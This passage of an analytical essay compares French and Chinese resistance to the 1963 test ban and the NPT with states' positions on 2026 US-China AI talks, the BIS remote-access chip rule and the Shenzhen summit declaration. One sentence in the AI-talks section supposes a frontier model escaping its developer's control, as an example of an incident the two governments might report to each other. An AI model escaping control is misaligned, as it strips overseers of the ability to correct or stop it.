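The statement ends by declaring Taiwan's signature and ratification "null and void". This is the document's only legal claim against another party's membership, and it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

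By 2011 China's foreign ministry was calling the treaty the cornerstone of the international effort against proliferation. Chinese state media acknowledge the reversal. CGTN's *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty* (2019) says that in the 1970s China considered the treaty a conspiracy by the two superpowers.

### The timing of the decision

Joining the NPT did not require China to give up any weapons. This made the decision easier, but it was also true in 1968, so it cannot explain why China waited until 1992.

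The opening of the Chinese economy after Mao's death in 1976 better explains the change of direction. China wanted foreign reactors, and exporting countries were more willing to sell to a member of the IAEA that had promised not to spread weapons. This explanation fits the steps of 1984 well but China's accession to the NPT in 1992 less well, because the treaty requires safeguards only on exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, and it defined China as a nuclear-weapon state. NPT members could already sell to China, and France, which was not a member, sold it reactors in the 1980s. Joining may have made further sales politically easier, especially American ones, since Congress was worried about Chinese exports.

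The Los Angeles Times report offers more evidence for the wish to repair China's standing after June 1989, when the army killed pro-democracy demonstrators in Beijing. Kaifu was the first head of government from a major industrial democracy to visit since then, and Li Peng told him of the decision in person. The announcement suited a Japanese visitor because Japan was the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, and its government had long pressed the remaining states to sign. The United States had also been pressing China. In June, Under Secretary of State Reginald Bartholomew had come to Beijing largely to persuade it to join, and said that doing so would be a "major contribution". The report shows what the announcement was useful for, but not what Chinese leaders said to one another when they made the decision.

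After Mitterrand's announcement of 3 June, China was the only acknowledged nuclear power that had neither joined the treaty nor said it would. South Africa joined on 10 July, a month before Li spoke. There is no sign that Beijing was following South Africa's example, but some of China's old friends in Africa joined at about the same time. Only four countries had voted against the treaty in the General Assembly in 1968: Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia. Huge crowds welcomed Tanzania's president to Beijing six days after that vote. Albania joined in September 1990, and Zambia and Tanzania joined in May and June 1991. By August, Cuba was the only one of the four still outside the treaty with China.

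The Soviet threat had also faded. Mikhail Gorbachev visited Beijing in May 1989 to end the long quarrel between the two governments. The Soviet Union's collapse came too late to cause the decision. The country ceased to exist on 26 December 1991, three days before the standing committee voted but more than four months after Li's announcement.

China probably moved towards the treaty during the 1980s because of its economic opening, and joined when it did because of its isolation from 1989 to 1991. In *China and Global Nuclear Order*, Leveringhaus adds a motive that is harder to measure. She argues that China has long tried to appeal to both the small club of great powers and the developing world, and that calculations of power do not fully explain its hesitations.

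China's actions since it joined the treaty give this some support. In March 2017, when non-nuclear states opened talks at the United Nations on banning nuclear weapons, China stayed away like the other four nuclear-weapon states, but unlike them it made an effort to express regret. In 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still asking the nuclear-weapon states to promise not to seek permanent possession of their weapons.

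## Whether the treaties were a two-power arrangement

France and China had not seen the records of the negotiations when they accused the superpowers of arranging the world between them. The American records of the July 1963 talks in Moscow are now public, and they support parts of the accusation and contradict others.

### Who wrote the test ban

The test ban took shape on the afternoon of 15 July, when Khrushchev met Harriman and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, in his Kremlin office for a little over three hours. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev would not accept any inspections, not even the two or three he had offered earlier. American scientists still thought they needed inspections to identify underground tests, so the only remaining option was a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which all three governments were ready to sign.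 They initialled it ten days later.

Britain helped bring about the talks. Macmillan had joined Kennedy in writing to Khrushchev in June, and the Western draft that Harriman handed over was a joint American and British text from August 1962. Hailsham also attended the private meetings with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. But he had been instructed to accept whatever Washington and Moscow agreed on a partial ban, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom to the Department*. In Barnett's *Memorandum from Barnett to Sullivan, July 30*, a British participant, Duncan Wilson, describes Harriman as the great man of the meeting. Britain could have refused to sign, but it had decided beforehand not to block an agreement, so in practice the United States and the Soviet Union settled the terms.

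The three sponsors also settled some of the terms for their own convenience. Gromyko asked on 22 July whether an amendment should need two thirds of the members or a simple majority. The State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22* records Harriman's answer that a simple majority would make it easier for the three sponsors to do what they wished. Each sponsor would have a veto anyway, so the lower threshold only reduced the number of other countries they would need to persuade. Harriman thought the Americans and Soviets might want to amend the treaty to allow digging with nuclear explosives, which it forbade. Khrushchev had told him about plans to dig canals and reverse the flow of a river, and the Americans were considering a new canal across Panama.

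The Soviet draft listed France as an original signatory, according to a U.S. State Department note, and a Soviet negotiator noticed that the Western draft did not mention France. Hailsham and Harriman had the Soviet reference removed because they found it embarrassing to discuss France's obligations in its absence. Khrushchev agreed that this would be tactless. The final treaty gives its original parties a veto over amendments, so France might have had one too if it had agreed to sign as an original party.

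De Gaulle had mostly complained about being bypassed over the non-aggression pact, but the Americans refused to bypass their allies on it. Gromyko pressed for the pact at meeting after meeting. Harriman and Hailsham answered each time that they could not settle it without consulting their allies, and Harriman warned that de Gaulle would be very difficult if they tried. They promised only to discuss it with those allies.

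### What each superpower wanted done about the other's ally

Harriman asked Gromyko privately whether the three sponsors should work together to bring in other countries. Gromyko said yes, but called France a special case, since it was a nuclear power "although perhaps not very important one" (Harriman, in *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23*). In the formal session that day, Gromyko had said that if France stayed out and kept testing, Moscow would want to re-examine the situation and might say so publicly. According to the U.S. State Department, Washington replied that a Soviet statement about France would oblige the United States to make a similar one about China, so each government was holding the other responsible for an ally that the other could not control.

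Kennedy wanted Moscow not only to get China's signature on a test ban treaty but also to help stop the Chinese bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) traces his efforts through declassified files. In January 1963 he told his National Security Council that the main purpose of a test ban treaty was to "halt or delay" a Chinese bomb. Harriman wrote to him the next day that the two superpowers together could compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary". A Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, drafted a plan that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes. In May, Bundy suggested to the Soviet ambassador that they privately exchange views on the Chinese programme, but the ambassador refused to discuss it.

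On 15 July Kennedy instructed Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev would do neither. When Harriman first mentioned China that day, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. He later argued that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", since countries without such weapons shouted the loudest.

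That August, People's Daily denounced a US–Soviet alliance against China. Kennedy had hoped for something quite close to that, but Khrushchev had just turned it down. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department*, Harriman suggested on 18 July that Khrushchev would instead try to get as many countries as possible to sign the treaty, to isolate China among the poorer nations whose support it wanted. A Soviet editor, Yuri Zhukov, had told him that "all 130 countries" should join and that pressure from Africa would then be extremely great. Harriman thought the theory was still too vague to act on.

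Moscow may have cared so much about France because China was not alone in refusing as long as France refused too. Burr and Richelson write that Khrushchev could not agree to isolate Beijing while France held out. De Gaulle's refusal may therefore have protected Mao a little, although Khrushchev would also have found it hard to justify moving against another socialist state.

### How much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty the superpowers wrote

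The United States and the Soviet Union wrote Articles I and II, the core of the NPT, by themselves, as French diplomats observed at the time. Britain helped sponsor the finished treaty but had much less to do with those two articles.

The main obstacle to an agreement on proliferation had been West Germany's planned share in the multilateral force, a fleet of missile ships that the United States had proposed to put under NATO control. When Bundy raised China in May 1963, the Soviet ambassador changed the subject to the force. Kennedy considered giving up the force in return for an agreement, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved in it. Harriman stopped pressing the subject in Moscow partly because he expected the Soviets to bring up the force. By 1966 the United States had let the plan lapse, and the two governments could agree on the clause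 against transferring nuclear weapons.

Neither superpower invented the idea of a non-proliferation treaty. Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, began proposing one at the United Nations in 1958, and in December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for such an agreement. Under the Irish plan, states with nuclear weapons would not hand them over to others, and states without them would not make or acquire them. The plan already contained the division into two classes that People's Daily attacked in 1968. Ireland was neutral, had no prospect of a bomb and gained no status from the plan. It evidently preferred an unequal rule to a world with many more nuclear states.

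States without nuclear weapons also changed the terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The joint American and Soviet draft of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in its preamble and set no end date. By January 1968 the text had a separate article on disarmament, a stronger one on peaceful nuclear technology, and a term of 25 years, after which a majority of the members would decide how long to extend it. Mexico was a leading voice among the countries that had asked for such changes.

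Article VI, on disarmament, was a weak gain for the non-nuclear states because it sets no deadline. The limit on the treaty's duration helped them more, since the nuclear powers would eventually need their votes to extend it. Mexico and other non-aligned states used this leverage in 1990 to press for a complete test ban. The members extended the treaty indefinitely in May 1995, and the CTBT opened for signature sixteen months later. After the extension, the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to withhold their votes.

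The number of countries that joined is also evidence against the idea that two powers imposed the treaty, though weaker evidence than it seems. Some of them, such as South Korea and the governments of Eastern Europe, depended on a superpower for their defence and were in no position to refuse. Sweden was not in that position, and it joined even though the American and Soviet chairmen had dismissed its proposal on inspections.

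### Why rivals would collude

Some political scientists now use language close to the French and Chinese charge. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the superpowers colluded to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, somewhat as firms in a cartel collude to keep prices high.

An ally with its own bomb can help a superpower deter their common enemy, but it also becomes harder to lead. Both superpowers learned this from France's quarrel with NATO and China's quarrel with Moscow, and each came to prefer that its own allies stay without nuclear weapons. But neither wanted to restrain its allies alone. If Washington kept the bomb from West Germany while Moscow gave it to China, Washington would suffer the political damage and Moscow would get the advantage. By colluding, they could share the burden of enforcement, and each could make sure that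 the other was not exploiting its restraint.

Two governments cannot coerce a hundred others, so Coe and Vaynman argue that collusion is practical only if most states comply willingly, as part of a bargain. A non-nuclear state has a reason to comply if it believes that the superpowers will also stop its neighbours. Hal Brands, a historian who discusses the article in a review forum (Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*), considers this expectation crucial because it means a country can give up the bomb without falling behind its rivals.

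If this theory is right, a superpower will pressure its friends as well as its enemies, and a state that refuses to join or breaks the rules will not be able to play one superpower against the other. Coe and Vaynman tested these predictions against data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or comply with it, and they report that the results support the theory. They also conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found.

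The Moscow talks look like an early failure of this kind of collusion. Each government disliked the idea of the other's ally having a bomb, but there was no exchange that both would accept. The Americans also could not easily act alone. In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had advised that Soviet cooperation might determine whether China gave way quickly or the conflict escalated. After Khrushchev's refusal, the Pentagon asked for a plan for a conventional attack, and Bundy listened to a proposal from Taiwan for a commando raid. By October 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's government had decided not to stop the Chinese test.

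France and China fit the theory better as the reason for the superpowers to collude than as the targets. Both stayed out of the NPT for more than two decades, and the superpowers did not jointly punish them for it. From 1970 the United States even helped the French weapons programme. Perhaps coercion made sense only before a country had the bomb. The treaty's terms fit this explanation, since they classed both countries as nuclear-weapon states.

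The historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks the theory gives France and China too much importance. According to Maddux and Macdonald's forum, he puts more weight on Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany and on the superpowers' new ability to destroy each other, which forced them to accept the existing order in Europe. The importance of the NATO fleet in the negotiations supports his point about Germany. He also argues that both superpowers put non-proliferation aside when it conflicted with more important aims. In Pakistan's case, for example, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington still objected to the nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

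When Beijing and Paris objected to joint rule, they assumed that whatever the superpowers did together must be at everyone else's expense. In Coe and Vaynman's account, though, the superpowers collude for selfish reasons and most other states still prefer the result, because it keeps their neighbours unarmed. The Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, now treats the old cooperation as something to revive. Its *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* says that this cooperation underpinned the whole non-proliferation system.

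### Whether the aim was to preserve rank

The sponsors privately admitted much of what their critics said about the test ban. Khrushchev told Harriman and Hailsham that there had already been enough tests, that more were hardly necessary, and that there was an adequate basis for building more weapons. Gromyko said nobody could deny that the treaty was not disarmament "or even beginning of disarmament". De Gaulle told the press much the same thing as Khrushchev two weeks after Khrushchev's remarks.

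Khrushchev also said that a country could explode a bomb without being able to build an arsenal, as France and Britain knew. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had accumulated nuclear weapons, he said, and they were more or less equal. He was arguing that a Chinese test would not change the balance of power, so he was describing the superpowers' position more than proposing to defend it. If he believed this, he had little need of a treaty to stop China from challenging that position.

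American motives are better documented. *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin 2015) argues that since 1945 American strategy has aimed to stop other countries from getting the bomb, separately from containing communism. According to the abstract published by the Rising Powers Initiative, Washington applied its measures "to friend and foe alike", both to protect itself from nuclear attack and to keep its freedom of action. By Gavin's account, the United States would have had these motives even without a Soviet partner. He also thinks global security was at most a welcome by-product.

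Freedom of action is close to what de Gaulle and Mao meant by dominance. In a 1961 study, the State Department predicted that a Chinese bomb would loosen Asian countries' ties to Washington, which is a concern about influence. But Kennedy offered France nuclear help, so he was not defending a two-power arrangement. He singled out China because he expected it to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s. Preserving American power was certainly one purpose of the test ban, and in January 1963 Kennedy said its main purpose was to stop China from getting the bomb. There is less evidence that the American and Soviet governments had a joint plan to preserve their rank. They wanted different things from the treaty, and Kennedy failed to stop the Chinese bomb.

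### Principle or need

France and China's need to test nuclear weapons could explain why they refused the 1963 test ban, but not why they refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| | Effect on French and Chinese weapons | Part in writing it | Formal power | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Would have ended open-air tests that both still needed | None | None; only the three sponsors have a veto | Never joined |
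| NPT, 1968 | None | None; France left its seat empty and China had none | Veto over amendments once they joined | Joined in 1992 |
| CTBT, 1996 | Ended tests that both had finished | Both negotiated it | Treaty cannot enter into force without either | Signed in 1996 |

The need to test explains well why France and China refused the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, and why both could sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. It does not explain why neither joined the 1963 treaty after ending its open-air tests, when joining would have meant giving up almost nothing. But they also had very little to gain by joining, so they may have stayed out as much from indifference as from pride.

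France and China both said that they refused the NPT because it was unequal. The treaty was just as unequal in 1992, when both joined it with the privileged status of nuclear-weapon states, so equality between states cannot have been their condition for joining.

Refusing to sign did little harm to French and Chinese interests. France wanted a non-nuclear Germany and China gained from a non-nuclear Japan, and both got this without signing. They also kept more freedom over what they exported. That freedom probably mattered more to China, which was helping Pakistan, than to France, which had promised to behave like a member. Because they could keep these advantages without harm to themselves, self-interest does not explain why either government would later give them up.

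The relationship between Washington and Moscow had changed more than anything else by 1992. In 1968, French diplomats and People's Daily had both objected above all to the two powers acting together. By signing, France and China would have let those two governments assign them a place in the world, even if it was a high one. Both countries had built the bomb partly to escape that kind of dependence. Sinha records that China promoted its future weapon as the first bomb ever produced by Asia, and that its spokesman called Moscow chauvinistic for saying that other socialist states depended on Soviet nuclear power for their survival.

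The best explanation of the NPT refusals seems to be that France and China sincerely objected to the superpowers deciding how states ranked, though not to ranks themselves, and could refuse to sign because the treaty would give them most of its benefits anyway. By 1991 the US–Soviet partnership was disappearing, nearly everyone else had joined, and staying out had begun to hurt their reputations. China had faced further obstacles in 1968, since the Cultural Revolution made any agreement with the superpowers hard to imagine and Taiwan soon signed the treaty.

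### What the refusals cost the treaties

The test ban survived France's and China's refusals to join. Kennedy's officials had meant to reconsider the treaty if China appeared about to test, and Gromyko had made a similar threat about France, but both superpowers stayed in the treaty when France and China tested.

The treaty was also a weaker barrier than Harriman claimed. He told Khrushchev that no country could acquire a nuclear capability without testing in the atmosphere, but India, which had signed the treaty, exploded a nuclear device underground in 1974.

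Few countries seem to have stayed out of the NPT because France or China did. Of the four countries that voted against it in 1968, all but Cuba joined before China. North Korea, which had sided with China against the test ban, also joined before China, in 1985. India, Pakistan and Israel have stayed out even since France and China joined, so the French and Chinese refusals were evidently not what kept them out. Argentina and Brazil joined after France and China, later in the 1990s, but more likely because they had ended their own nuclear rivalry by then.

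China's bomb, which came two years after the border war, affected India much more than China's refusal to sign the NPT did. If Mao had signed in 1968, China would have kept its nuclear weapons, and India would have faced the same threat from a treaty member.

The clearest harm from France and China staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was in Pakistan. If China had been a member, its help to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme would have broken Article I. Membership might not have stopped China, which was accused of selling Pakistan enrichment equipment even after joining. But China would have had to hide a treaty breach, and other members would have had grounds to object. The harm from France's absence is less clear, since a member could lawfully have sold Pakistan the plant France agreed to supply, as long as it was under inspection.

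Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. France and China already had them before the NPT existed, so their refusal to join did not directly add to that number. Pakistan is the only one of the nine that France and China both helped to get the bomb sooner while they were outside the treaty.

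## The US–China talks on AI in 2026 and the states outside them

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. By late November they had agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not published any agreement that limits what either country may build or that, like the test ban and the NPT, calls for other countries to give something up.

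States outside the talks therefore have no US–China treaty on AI to reject. They have had to respond to an American chip rule that applies to their data centres, and to a summit at which Trump, Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on matters that concern everyone.

### What the two governments agreed

The main agreement dates from Xi's state visit to Washington in September. According to the White House's list of results, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the governments set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. The White House gave no date for opening the channel, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).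 It also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

These gaps matter because an incident report can embarrass the government that sends it. If an American or Chinese model escaped its developer's control, the other government would want to know at once, but a full report would also show how capable the model was. Without an agreed definition of an incident, each government can decide which ones to report through the channel.

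Trump did not present the September agreement as a restraint. On the last day of the visit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, but warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

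According to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), a state newspaper, Xi told Trump at Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it always remains under human control. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. In a television interview the next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

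This understanding is the closest the two governments have come to limiting themselves, but it is unclear how much it would limit them. Bessent first spoke of any military decision and then only of major actions, which would be a much narrower commitment. In his reported remarks, Xi did not mention the military. By 20 November the United States had published no account of its own, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Xi and President Joe Biden had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding may extend that principle to conventional operations. It is a statement of intent, with no text or means of verification, and it places no obligations on other countries.

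The reports of what Bessent and Xi said at Shenzhen do not mention a session of the dialogue or the opening of the channel. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami.

The arrangement also depends heavily on the two men. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump had two years left in office, and his party had just lost ground in the midterm elections. NDTV reported that Zhu Feng, a Chinese scholar at Nanjing University, called the meeting the friendliest of the year but thought it would not change America's choice to compete strategically with China.

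### Talking like joint leaders

Little of this amounts to joint rule, but some of the language suggests it. In the 1960s, mostly critics spoke of the superpowers running the world together, whereas Trump has used a similar idea as a boast. After meeting Xi in the autumn of 2025, he called it a "G2" meeting and predicted that it would lead to everlasting peace. *Pēc tikšanās ar Sji Dzjiņpinu Tramps izplatījis noslēpumainu paziņojumu par “mūžīgo mieru*, an article on the Latvian news site LA.LV, explains that American economists introduced the term in 2005 for possible cooperation between the world's two leading economies.

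Xi is more careful. At the White House in September, he said that both countries had a responsibility to develop AI for good and keep it under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. He added that their cooperation might not solve every global problem, but that many would be hard to address without it. In November, Bessent spoke of reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership".

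A government in Paris or Delhi could read these remarks as a claim to decide for others or as ordinary summit courtesy. The second reading fits better with what Washington and Beijing have done. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is still the H200, which he described as second-tier. The United States would presumably not withhold better chips from a partner in a condominium.

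### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, released a rule that does make demands on other countries. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best American chips can still use them remotely by renting time on them in a data centre in a third country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the rule as the first to extend export controls from shipping chips to renting out their computing power.

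BIS now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or about twenty other restricted countries. The companies' subsidiaries abroad count too. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS scores a chip by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 750 of them, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that leading laboratories use to train frontier AI.

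The control also applies to chips after they are sold. If a data centre in Germany bought American chips for European customers and later wanted to rent a thousand H100s to a Chinese firm, it would need American permission, even though neither company is American and the chips would stay where they are. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The data centre would also have to investigate who owns its customers. If it refused to give its supplier that information, the supplier would have to assume the worst about their ownership, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

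Katten stresses that the rule does not ban American chips from data centres in allied countries. But advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that they will end up elsewhere. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report every month. A Brazilian company building a data centre in Brazil therefore needs a licence for chips that an American company can import there without one.

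BIS also said that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it might respond by restricting imports or blacklisting firms, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule's legal basis may be weak. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also backed a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The law firm WilmerHale makes these points in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and says the rule appears to be an attempt to regulate a service that foreigners provide outside the United States.

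The rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, under which the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. That system came closer to the NPT's legal classes than anything now in force, but Washington never enforced it. The new rule still treats countries unequally, but BIS can add countries to the list of five or remove them on its own. Brazil and Malaysia did not negotiate the terms and cannot veto a change.

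The complaint of unequal duties therefore fits the chip rule quite well, but the charge of condominium does not, because the United States wrote the rule alone to hold back China. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. BIS had scheduled the rule to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. It also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the drafting, so Bessent, who was explaining the dialogue with China, also led a department responsible for the new restrictions on it.

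In the week before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A government like Malaysia's may comply with American controls even if it dislikes them, because its data centres need the chips. France and China had no such dependence, because they could carry out nuclear tests with their own materials on territory they controlled.

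### Other places to write the rules

China still speaks as an outsider. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the proposal at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn. Li's warning resembles Beijing's 1963 denunciation of a "nuclear monopoly", and the remedy is also similar, a body open to all countries rather than an arrangement among the strongest.

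China has some grounds for the complaint, since American export controls are meant to keep it behind. But it is also now one of the few countries with frontier AI, and it discusses incidents with Washington in a channel no other country can join. Poorer countries may welcome a Chinese-sponsored organisation for the access it promises, as some welcomed Chinese statements on nuclear weapons, but they may also notice that China has a private arrangement with the United States.

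France has tried to gather a wider group of countries around its own text. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron hosted an AI summit in Paris with India as co-chair. About sixty countries, including China, endorsed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Macron had announced on the eve of the summit that investors would put about 109 billion euros into AI in France.

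This is a different kind of independence from that of de Gaulle, who left France's seat at the Geneva talks empty and built nuclear weapons. Macron also wanted French computing power, but he offered to chair the meeting and supply the text. Choosing India as co-chair helped answer the suspicion that Europeans only wanted to join the leading powers themselves. The resulting statement was weak because it bound nobody and the United States, which has the leading laboratories, stayed out of it. A middle power can write an agreement without the Americans, but it will then have little influence over the companies that matter most.

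The forums where other states meet with both powers are also under strain. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Washington had removed much of the substance from the agenda of the December G20 and was treating the summit as a setting for Trump to meet Xi. If the sources are right, India, Brazil, France and the other members would be attending a summit whose main business was between the US and China.

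### The Shenzhen declaration

Immediately after their own talks on 19 November, Trump and Xi sat down with Putin for the first meeting ever held between the leaders of the three countries. They issued a "peace declaration" with four main points, which the Greek newspaper Ta Nea lists from the Chinese state news agency in Ta Nea's *Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν μπορεί να κερδηθεί* (2026):

- As permanent members of the Security Council, the three countries would promote reform of the United Nations.
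- They would increase the production and supply of refined oil products.
- They held that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies should not abuse their jurisdiction, and that other states should respect the immunity of state officials.
- They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

None of these concerns AI. The declaration also does not mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Putin acknowledged that it set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

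The third point is less innocuous than the other two. The International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Putin more than three years ago over alleged war crimes in Ukraine, which Moscow denies. Three powerful governments did agree on how this court, which many other states had built, should treat leaders like their own. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," said Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London, who thought this the most interesting part.

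China still argued partly as an outsider on nuclear weapons. Trump wanted the United States, Russia and China to negotiate reductions, but China has consistently refused, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Mitterrand had used a similar argument to keep France out of such talks. Xi said in Shenzhen that nuclear weapons should be banned and destroyed, as China had proposed in 1963. Even a state included in talks among the leading powers can therefore use the outsiders' old arguments on a subject where it is behind.

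### Yalta again

Many Europeans compared the Shenzhen meeting to the Yalta conference of 1945, as de Gaulle had done with the superpowers' talks in 1963. The three leaders did little to discourage the comparison. Putin and Xi both said that their countries and the United States had special responsibilities as the main victors of the Second World War, which put China in the place Britain had held at Yalta. This comes from Digi24's *Ialta 2.0, doar o ocazie pentru poze*, a Romanian summary of reporting in the London Times.

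On the same day, more than thirty leaders met in Berlin as the Coalition of the Willing, a group of 36 countries that support Ukraine. German officials told the Financial Times that they had chosen the date so that European governments could respond quickly and together, according to *Şenzen'e Berlin'den yanıt*, an article on the Turkish news site Bianet.

Their statements were about Ukraine and European security. They show how these governments react when great powers seem to be deciding without them, but they can't be read as the governments' position on AI.

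President Volodymyr Zelensky made the broadest objection. He called it a colossal mistake for big countries to think they could decide the fate of the whole world alone, and said nobody could decide the fate of a country, however small, without involving it. *Ce au pus la cale Trump, Putin și Xi*, by the Moldovan broadcaster PRO TV Chișinău, reports his remarks and those of the leader of Britain's opposition Conservatives, who thought Trump, Putin and Xi seemed to be dividing the world into spheres, with Asia for China, the western hemisphere for the United States and Europe for Russia.

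Mark Rutte, the secretary general of NATO, however, found it normal for nuclear powers to meet and was not worried about a new Yalta. President Gitanas Nausėda of Lithuania also declined to call the summit a new division of the world, but he questioned why China and Russia should lead United Nations reform while keeping their vetoes. The declaration contained no proposal on the veto or on new members of the Security Council. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan had asked in September for more permanent and temporary seats. They want a larger share in an unequal institution, much as France and China in 1992 accepted the privileged rank that the NPT gave them.

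Analysts quoted in the international press called the comparison with Yalta exaggerated, and they have the stronger argument, since the leaders at Shenzhen did not draw a border or announce a settlement. But Europeans were partly worried about the format, and that concern does not depend on the results, because even a harmless first meeting can establish who gets invited to the second.

The Europeans wanted to join the talks and help write the settlement. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that nobody could take decisions about Ukraine without Ukraine in the room, or about European security without Europe represented. Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine published their own terms, including legally binding guarantees for Ukraine and a European-led force after a ceasefire. Trump's envoys, Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff, came to Berlin and supported a European place in the talks.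 Putin said he did not object to one, though he wanted to discuss the conditions in Moscow first. The Europeans therefore had some success within the day, at least in words. Outsiders can make such demands more easily when they have something the powers need, and any settlement in Ukraine would rely on European money and probably European troops.

Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, spoke more bluntly about history than the other leaders in Berlin. He dismissed the Shenzhen meeting as a photo opportunity and gave each leader a piece of the Berlin Wall. He said that Yalta had divided Europe and that his government would not let that happen again. He also said that a Yalta format would not bring peace, and that talks involving Ukraine and Europe could succeed only if the participants conducted them together.

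Macron's answer is less certain because the reports differ. Digi24 reports him saying that the world would not allow itself to be "reorganised from above", which comes close to de Gaulle's refusal in 1963 to accept an arrangement made without France. Bianet reports only that he did not think the declaration amounted to a reordering of the world. Both are translations, perhaps of the same remark, but they point to different policies. If Macron believes that three powers are reorganising the world, he has a reason to organise against them, whereas if he thinks they have merely issued a statement, he can wait and keep asking for a seat.

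## How far the nuclear precedent carries over to an AI agreement

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI and asked every other country to stay below a set threshold. Such an agreement is hypothetical, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* advised low expectations before the September 2026 summit. But researchers have already described what it might contain in enough detail to consider how countries in the position France and China were in during the Cold War would respond.

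### A draft with two governments in charge

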